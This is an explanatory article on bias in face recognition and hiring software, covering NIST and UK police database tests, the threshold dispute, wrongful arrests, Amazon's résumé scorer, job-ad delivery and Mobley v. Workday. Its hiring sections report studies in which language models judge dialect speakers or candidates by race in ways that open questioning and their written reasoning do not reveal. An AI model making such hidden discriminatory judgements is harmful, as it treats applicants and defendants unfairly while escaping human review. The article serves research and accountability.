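The term "face recognition" covers three tasks. A program that classifies faces by sex labels the face in a photograph "male" or "female" without identifying the person. A program that compares two faces, such as a traveller's and the one in her passport, estimates whether they belong to the same person. According to the parliamentary research office POST, it turns each face into a numerical template and computes how similar the two templates are. A score above the threshold counts as a match. In a database search, the program compares one photograph with every photograph on file and returns the most similar faces.

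A search is much more likely to produce a false match than a single comparison is. A program that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million would let through one in a million people who tried to use a stranger's passport at a passport gate. In a search of 19 million custody photographs, roughly the number in Britain's Police National Database, the same program would wrongly match about 19 strangers.

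### Gender Shades and the tests by NIST

The best-known study of the subject, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well three companies' commercial programs guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the two researchers gathered photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use.

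| Share of faces given the wrong sex | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was right about 94% of the time overall, but its errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. A customer who saw only the overall figure would have missed this, and testing by skin type alone or by sex alone would have understated it.

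Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after the three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. At Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, it was 31.4% and 22.5%. The companies that *Gender Shades* had named might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests that bad publicity helped. The fall in error rates shows that developers could remove most of a very large gap within about a year.

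A program may misjudge a woman's sex and still recognise her, so the results above don't measure how well programs tell one person from another. In 2019 the US standards institute, NIST, tested this with 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When the algorithms compared pairs of faces, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. They were also more common for women than for men. False negatives differed much less.

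Some algorithms from Chinese developers did not have the usual excess of false positives for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data were part of the cause. In database searches, NIST could detect no difference between demographic groups for a few of the most accurate algorithms.

NIST has kept testing new algorithms, and false positive rates still differ widely between demographic groups, even near the top of its rankings. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a finding covered by the Federation of American Scientists about the top-performing system as of March 2025. False positives were 358 times as common for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

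This ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't measure how often errors occur. If the false match rate for the men were one in 10 million, the rate for the women would be about one in 28,000. That would hardly matter at a passport gate, but it could produce many false matches in a search of a large database with photos of many older West African women.

### The test of the UK police database

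British police search the Police National Database with Cognitec software. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software on 401 volunteers from the police cadets and agencies for actors and extras. The volunteers posed for custody-style photographs and took selfies, and staff also photographed them indoors and outdoors. The scientists added photographs of the volunteers to about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups, Asian, Black and white women and Asian, Black and white men.

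They ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in the database, and the software ranked the right person first in 3,510. But without a threshold, the software returns a list of faces for every search, even when the person isn't in the database. The scientists therefore ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph left out, and counted any face that scored above the threshold as a false positive.

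| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

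At 0.80 the rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5%, almost all of it due to Black women. The exact ratios at this threshold are unreliable because the test included only 60 Black women, and the 0.04% rate for white people probably reflects a single false match. But the difference is far too large to be chance.

Raising the threshold makes the gap smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. At 0.70, Black women's false positive rate is 60 percentage points above the white rate and about six times as high. At 0.80, it is only 10 points above but roughly 250 times as high. We'd expect this if the scores of strangers follow a similar bell curve in each group but run somewhat higher for Black women. Far out on the curve, a small shift makes a tiny rate many times larger. People can therefore make the software look worse by quoting the ratio or better by quoting the percentage points.

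At the strict threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, so that inequality disappeared, but another was exposed in missed matches. The software found 98% of the Asian volunteers it should have found, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. For Black men the figure was 83%. A missed match can harm a crime victim by leaving the offender unidentified, and police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people.

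A false match in this kind of search harms a stranger in the database who resembles the person in the CCTV image and usually belongs to the same group. Each group's share of the harm therefore also depends on whom the police search for. When the laboratory gave each group an equal share of the searches, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates and white men 4%. When it matched the searches to arrest figures, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%.

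The laboratory rightly concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But Black women account for about 1% of arrests in those figures and white men for 69%, so Black women still turned up as wrong top candidates about nine times as often as their share of arrests would suggest.

The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test database, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike, and CCTV stills are usually much worse than photographs of cooperative volunteers. Police searches could therefore produce false positives at 0.90 even though the laboratory test produced none.

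### The argument over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold for a potential match, which made the bias much smaller. The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but said it had made "a once effective tactic" much less useful.

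Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the reporters what threshold forces were using. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings gives the software's success rate at that threshold as over 99% when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below. If the Home Office took its figure from the same test, police were using a threshold at which the differences between groups were large. The Home Office described these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

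It is unclear whether the forces were wrong to object to raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. In the laboratory, the change lost only about 7% of the correct matches, but the police lost three-quarters of their potential matches. Most of the lost leads may have pointed to the wrong people, in which case the forces gave up little of value. Correct matches may also score much lower when the photograph is a blurred CCTV still, in which case the higher threshold hid many real suspects. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. To find out how much each contributed, the forces would have to record how many leads at each setting turned out to be right.

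A review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted positive results from only 81 of 4,006 after-the-event searches, or 2%. If English searches are similar, this suggests that most potential matches produce no positive result. The comparison is rough, because the Scottish total includes searches of a database of child abuse images and officers may not record every success. Police could also have chosen a threshold between the extremes. At 0.85, the software still found 97.4% of the people it should have found in laboratory tests, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

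The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not heard about any of this. Its deputy commissioner complained in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that officials had kept quiet despite regular contact with the office. APCC (2025), the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". Capon and Bostrom had worried about software that nobody could understand, but in this case the laboratory measured the bias precisely, and the problem was that the people with the results didn't share them.

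The government has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups, but gives no error rates. The old algorithm also had settings without false positives, so the benefit will depend on which threshold the police adopt and whether they keep it when they get fewer leads.

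### Live cameras

Police also use face recognition live, by pointing cameras at a street and comparing passers-by with a watchlist. The results look much better than those from the national database. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were wrong, or about one in 200. This is partly because watchlists are much shorter than the database, so they contain fewer lookalikes. Ten false alerts are too few to compare error rates between groups reliably.

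The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another live system, using video of the same 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. At a threshold of 55 (this system has a different scale), with 180,000 faces on the watchlist, the software recognised 89% of the people it should have and gave seven false alerts. The laboratory found no significant differences between groups at that setting and considered the system equitable.

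With seven false alerts, involving an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man, the test could detect only a very large difference between the groups, so it doesn't prove that they fare equally. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, none of them for white volunteers, and the differences were statistically significant. At 40, the false positive rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. The underlying pattern is the same as in the Cognitec software, but a strict threshold mostly keeps it from affecting anyone. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 1,800 people, the laboratory expected even Black women to trigger a false alert only about once in 3,700 passes.

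A Cambridge University study of Essex Police's facial recognition cameras, published in March 2026, found that they correctly identified Black participants significantly more often than others, and men more often than women, Computer Weekly reports. The force paused its use of the cameras. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes the cameras as more likely to "target" Black people, but the finding was about correct identifications. Matt Bland, a criminologist on the study, explained that an offender on a watchlist who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught if he is Black.

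Essex Police (2026) replied that the main national concern had been about false alerts, a concern the two studies did not support. The laboratory had also found that Black men had the highest recognition rate, 94% against 86% for white men, though it could not rule out chance. Whether this difference is unfair depends on which measure of fairness one prefers, as in the argument about COMPAS. It does not directly harm innocent people, but it gives two equally wanted men different chances of arrest because of their race.

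Even if the software made no mistakes, police could still use it disproportionately on ethnic minorities. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone in the street and check the face on a phone. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those they selected but about 7% of the population, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That gap comes from officers' choices or from where they patrol. Partly for this reason, opponents such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US campaign group, consider police face recognition too dangerous even if it is fully accurate, as Guariglia (2025) explains in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

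### How a false match becomes an arrest

For face recognition to lead to the arrest of the wrong person, the software has to return a false match and someone has to act on it without finding out that it is wrong. The Home Office pointed to safeguards against the second mistake when it defended the database in 2025. It said that a trained operator looks at every result, an investigating officer reviews it again, and nobody is supposed to act without other evidence.

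Such checks can greatly reduce the number of mistakes, but they don't necessarily spread them more equally between groups. If officers caught 95% of false matches in every group, the ratio between groups would stay the same. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who aren't in the database would still put an innocent person under suspicion about once in 200 searches for Black women and once in 50,000 for white people.

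At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate for England and Wales examined how well the checks work, and it published its report in November 2026. Police had made 291,341 after-the-event searches in the year to March, and 74% had returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. In passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and needed further enquiries. Some acted on matches without enough corroboration, and in a small number of cases this led to "inappropriate investigative action". Users had also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. The inspectors noted that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

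The ICO audited five police forces and found that they complied with data-protection law less well in after-the-event searches than in live use, according to Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026). The measured bias is also larger in these database searches. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute and an independent oversight body.

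As of November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Two months later, according to POST, face recognition played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man. The earlier lack of reports was weak evidence that no wrongful arrests had happened, since people may not know that a face match made them suspects, and police don't always log the searches.

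The United States has more known cases. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches, after a search matched a poor security-camera image with his driving-licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 in a public lewdness case. Trevis Williams told The Chief, for its article *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6.

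White people have been victims too. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail from July 2025 because police in Fargo, North Dakota, had linked her to a bank fraud there. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee when the fraud took place.

Most of the early known victims were Black. The higher false positive rates are one possible reason, but Black Americans are also over-represented in police photograph collections, and police may run more searches for Black suspects. Nobody publishes the number of searches by race, so it isn't possible to calculate how much each factor contributes.

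The cases reveal more about how police checked the matches than about bias in the software. Before making an arrest, police could have compared the heights in Trevis Williams's case and asked for the bank records in Lipps's case. Even a program that made equally few mistakes with everyone would occasionally match the wrong person, and a careless officer could still arrest that person.

Officers who do look for confirmation may rely on evidence that can't provide it, such as someone picking the suspect out of a set of photographs, as happened in both Detroit cases. The software had searched a huge collection for the face most similar to the culprit's, so a witness was quite likely to choose that face even if it was the wrong one. An alibi or a phone record doesn't depend on resemblance, so it can expose the mistake. When Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024, its police agreed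 not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one.

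## What happened in hiring, from early screening tools to language models?

A company seldom finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers therefore can't calculate error rates for hiring software as they did for COMPAS and face recognition, and most of the evidence comes from press reports, lawsuits and experiments with invented applicants.

### Amazon's résumé scorer

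In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to read résumés and rate applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms.

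By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Barocas and Selbst had used women's colleges as a hypothetical example of what a program might learn from an employer's past rejections.

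Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but they could still have relied on others. An engineer might think to neutralise "women's" but is much less likely to think of "executed", and many such weak proxies can together reveal an applicant's sex.

People often cite the case as an example of software copying past prejudice, but whether it is one depends on what the models predicted, which Dastin doesn't specify. If they predicted whom Amazon had hired, a shortage of women in the records would not by itself produce a penalty. If Amazon had hired 10% of the men who applied and 10% of the few women, the word "women's" would not have helped an accurate model predict who was hired. A penalty would then suggest that recruiters had hired women at a lower rate than men. But if the models scored candidates by their resemblance to past applicants, the shortage would be enough to produce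 a penalty. Suppose "women's" appears on 1% of the résumés in Amazon's files and on 3% of those its software finds on the web. A model that scores résumés by their resemblance to the files will treat the word as fairly strong evidence against a candidate, even if no recruiter ever rejected a woman unfairly.

It is also unclear whether the models kept any woman from being hired. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the results. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team. Bias was not the only problem, as the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and gave almost random results.

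### Who sees a job advertisement

People can't apply for a job they never hear about, so software can affect hiring before anyone scores a résumé. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for various jobs and targeted them all at the same audience, but the advertisements reached different groups. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw advertisements for lumber-industry jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those who saw advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs were 85% female, and those who saw advertisements for taxi-company jobs were 75% Black.

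Facebook told advertisers where viewers lived but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build audiences with Black voters from some regions and white voters from others. A viewer's region then indicated their race.

The unevenness comes partly from how Facebook chooses which advertisement to show. It runs an auction for each viewer, and an advertisement's chances depend on the advertiser's bid and on Facebook's prediction of whether that viewer will respond. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a lumber job, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the advertisement is then worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If every rival advertisement is worth 1.5 cents, only men see the lumber advertisement. Real bids vary, so the split is less extreme, but the auction can turn a modest difference in predictions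 into a large difference in who hears about the job, much as a lending threshold does.

To find out whether Facebook's software was sorting the advertisements itself, Ali and colleagues made some of their pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank image but a computer could still read it. Delivery remained skewed, so viewers' reactions to the pictures could not have been the cause. Sweeney had been unable to separate these two explanations when she studied Google's advertisements.

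Competition between advertisers can also produce a gender gap in who sees an advertisement. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advertisement promoting careers in science and technology. More men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely to click. Other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so a campaign that minimised its costs reached more men.

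*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested a defence that platforms might offer for uneven delivery, that people see the jobs they are qualified for. It compared advertisements for pairs of jobs with similar requirements. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's include many more women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a larger share of men than the Instacart one, a gap that qualifications don't explain because the two jobs require similar ones. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn.

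In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case the same day. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under that law, and agreed to drop its tool for finding new audiences. It had already removed gender, age and postcode from the tool, with little effect. Meta also agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements, and said it would do the same for job and credit advertisements.

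Meta's new system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it. It estimates their race from surnames and postcodes, adds random noise to protect privacy, and adjusts bids to make the makeup of the two groups more similar. The settlement required the difference by sex to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and the difference by estimated race to be no more than 10% for 81.0%. If half the eligible audience were women, women would have to receive at least about 40% of the views to meet that limit.

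Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the mitigation system made delivery more even. But advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement also counts views instead of people, so Meta could improve its figures by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same women. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the original delivery system was unlawful.

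### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, which sells recruitment software to other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them.

The timing of some rejections suggested that a program had made them. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He also didn't get a job at Hewlett Packard, though he said its requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which could indicate his race and sex to a program even if neither was listed.

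Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, and that federal law makes employers responsible for hiring. Judge Rita Lin initially dismissed the case but let Mobley revise it. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin (2024) accepted one of his theories. The federal laws against job discrimination define an "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if companies delegate to it the job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview, whether it does this with software or with people.

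She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. An employer could use one to sort applicants by birthdate and delete everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designed its tool to screen out everyone from historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, it appeared that nobody would be. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry, that programmers and users could each escape blame. Under Lin's ruling, the vendor can in principle be held liable.

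The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she reasoned that the number and timing of the rejections, and the alleged bias in the training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley because of something other than his qualifications. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the tools discriminate.

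A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they may seem. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that same chance, independent of the others, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. But if the chance were one in 50, as it could easily be for popular jobs, about 13% of them would get none. To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare results between groups of applicants.

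In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can choose to join. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. Three more plaintiffs joined Mobley in bringing the case, which now includes claims of sex discrimination.

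Workday then asked the court to dismiss parts of the revised complaint. On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly refused, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She ruled that California's discrimination law can apply even to applicants who live and seek jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the alleged proxies also include patterns consistent with medical treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

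Workday denies all the claims. It says its tools make no hiring decisions and its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The second defence has the same weakness as the imaginary mortgage bank's, because a college or a career break can be a proxy for a protected trait. Workday's software may still treat these facts fairly, since a career break may also be relevant to some jobs.

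Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the test data, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and the tests were done for legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday.

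The plaintiffs can't compare Black and white applicants' results without the records. This would be true even if Workday's software were a simple points table with an easily explained formula. The magistrate judge did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday said that two companies had built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer chose whether to switch them on. It argued that, for most of the 15,000 people in the collective, there was no evidence that its AI had scored them. It added that the plaintiffs'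 expert had not analysed age, because the data in the case didn't include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also pointed out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so a list of unsuccessful ones can't show whether the feature changed the success rate. Comparing the two sets of employers is a sensible way to find out, but the comparison has to use the share of each group of applicants that got through.

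No court has yet found whether Workday's tools discriminate. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### How text models learn associations

Amazon's models gave weight to individual words. Newer programs represent words in a way that lets prejudices in ordinary writing affect hiring decisions, even if the employer's own records contain none.

A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a word. A program computes these lists from billions of words of text, giving similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. Researchers measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Differences between vectors can also carry meaning. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and add the one for "woman", the closest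 word, apart from those three, is "queen".

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied this arithmetic to vectors trained on Google News articles. As the title suggests, some of the results were stereotypes. The researchers generated 150 pairs of words that differed as "she" differs from "he", and asked ten people to judge each pair. For 29 of the pairs, at least half of the judges considered the pair stereotyped.

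The researchers also explained how this could affect recruitment. Suppose someone searches a university's website for a computer science student, and the search engine ranks pages by how similar their words are to the query. Two students, John and Mary, have identical pages except for their names. If the engine rates "John" as more similar than "Mary" to computing terms, it ranks John's page higher. The engine wasn't trained on hiring decisions, so an employer can't prevent this by correcting its own hiring records.

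Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, developed a systematic test. For a word *w* and two sets of words, A and B, they calculated

association(*w*) = average cosine between *w* and the words in A − average cosine between *w* and the words in B.

If A contains pleasant words and B unpleasant ones, a positive score means that *w* is closer to the pleasant words. Names common among white Americans scored higher than names common among Black Americans. Women's names were closer to words about family, and men's names to words about careers. These results matched biases that psychologists had found by timing people as they sorted words into categories.

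The vectors also reflected real facts about employment. Across 50 occupations, the larger the share of women in a job, the closer its name was to female words, with a correlation of 0.90. So a model can correctly learn that most nurses are women, but it is a mistake for a program to treat that fact as evidence about whether a particular man would be a good nurse.

### Judging people by dialect

After initial training, developers train large language models further to avoid offensive answers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) investigated what bias remains after that further training. They gave models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 texts in African American English and Standard American English, some with the same meaning in both. For example, "she be working late" in African American English means roughly "she usually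 works late" in Standard American English. The researchers asked each model to describe the person who had said the text, using prompts that did not mention race.

The models associated speakers of African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of other speakers. In hypothetical murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of these speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of other speakers.

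When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models mostly gave favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had reduced the prejudice the models expressed openly but not their prejudice towards the dialect. Larger models had the same problem. An employer that checked a model by asking for its opinions of different races would therefore have missed its prejudice towards the dialect.

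The experiment measured associations under artificial conditions, with the models having to choose a job or a verdict from almost no information. Few people write a résumé in the style of a social media post, so the results are more relevant to software that scores interview transcripts or interviews applicants by chat, where their dialects are more likely to appear.

### Résumé experiments that disagree

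A more direct test is to give a model the same résumé under different names. Economists had long tested human employers this way. Tests of language models have given conflicting results.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used more than 500 real résumés and a similar number of job descriptions from nine occupations. They added 120 first names associated with Black or white men or women. Three models turned each résumé and job description into a vector, and the researchers ranked the résumés by how similar their vectors were to the job description's.

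The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the statistical tests. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. Each test covers many résumés, so the first figure doesn't mean that a white applicant beats a Black applicant 85% of the time. The size of the effect depended on résumé length and on how common the name was in the models' training text.

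In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that chat models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men when prompts included realistic hiring details. They asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview each applicant. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points.

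The same thing happened when the researchers left race out and gave only a clue to it, such as the candidate's college. A recruiter could not have detected the preference by reading the models' written reasoning.

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal numbers that open models compute while they read. They first recorded these numbers for Black and white candidates and subtracted one group's average from the other's. The result is a direction *v* that carries information about race. Suppose that candidates in one group average 3 along this direction and those in the other average 1. The edit sets everyone to the midpoint, 2. If *h* is the model's original list of numbers and *v* has length 1, the edited list is

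*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + 2*v*.

This removes differences along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. After similar edits for race and sex, the gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even though the directions came from simple artificial examples. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a commercial model over the internet don't normally have.

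### Why the results differ

The two experiments used different kinds of models. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that produce vectors for search engines. All three were built from Mistral-7B, so they are not independent cases. Karvonen and Marks tested chat models, which their developers had trained to answer questions about people carefully. That training may have overcorrected when a name or college suggested someone's race, while leaving the prejudice against dialect in place.

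This can't be the whole explanation, because chat models don't always favour Black candidates. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five of them score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An experiment that reported only the average for Black candidates of both sexes might have missed the penalty for Black men.

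A model's bias also depends on how an employer asks for a judgement. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, but when they rated the résumés one at a time, the difference was very small. They also chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. This bias was larger than the one for sex, but an employer could cancel it out by asking twice and reversing the order.

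As in the face recognition tests, the size of a gap also depends on the threshold. If one group's scores run a fifth of a standard deviation higher, a model that accepts 97% of the lower-scoring group accepts 98% of the higher-scoring group, but a stricter model that accepts 50% of the lower-scoring group accepts 58% of the higher-scoring one. So some of the bias that appeared when Karvonen and Marks made their prompts more selective may already have been present with the less selective prompts. The descriptions of company culture may also have had an effect, particularly if they mentioned diversity.

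These experiments differ in several ways, so they don't show how much each difference affects the results. Their models also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced many of them. Results from 2026 don't show a consistent direction of bias either. In Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage experiment, published that year, small open models refused more applications from minority neighbourhoods, whereas Karvonen and Marks's larger models had favoured Black job candidates.

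Favouring women or Black applicants because of their sex or race can be disparate treatment too, so an employer can't treat a bias in that direction as harmless.

Average results can also mislead when an employer uses one tool for many jobs. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites Stanford research showing that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants.

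One way this can happen is if groups apply for different jobs, as in this example with invented numbers.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 67% |
| Office jobs | 60 of 150 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% |
| Both together | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 95% |

The tool easily passes the four-fifths test overall, although it fails for each kind of job. The overall figures hide the gap because most Black applicants in the example applied for warehouse jobs, which had a higher pass rate. If most had applied for office jobs, the overall figures could have shown a large gap even if the tool treated both groups equally within each job. Workday's argument that its customers' jobs need separate analysis is therefore reasonable, but that analysis might reveal more discrimination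 as easily as less.

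## What happened in health care and welfare?

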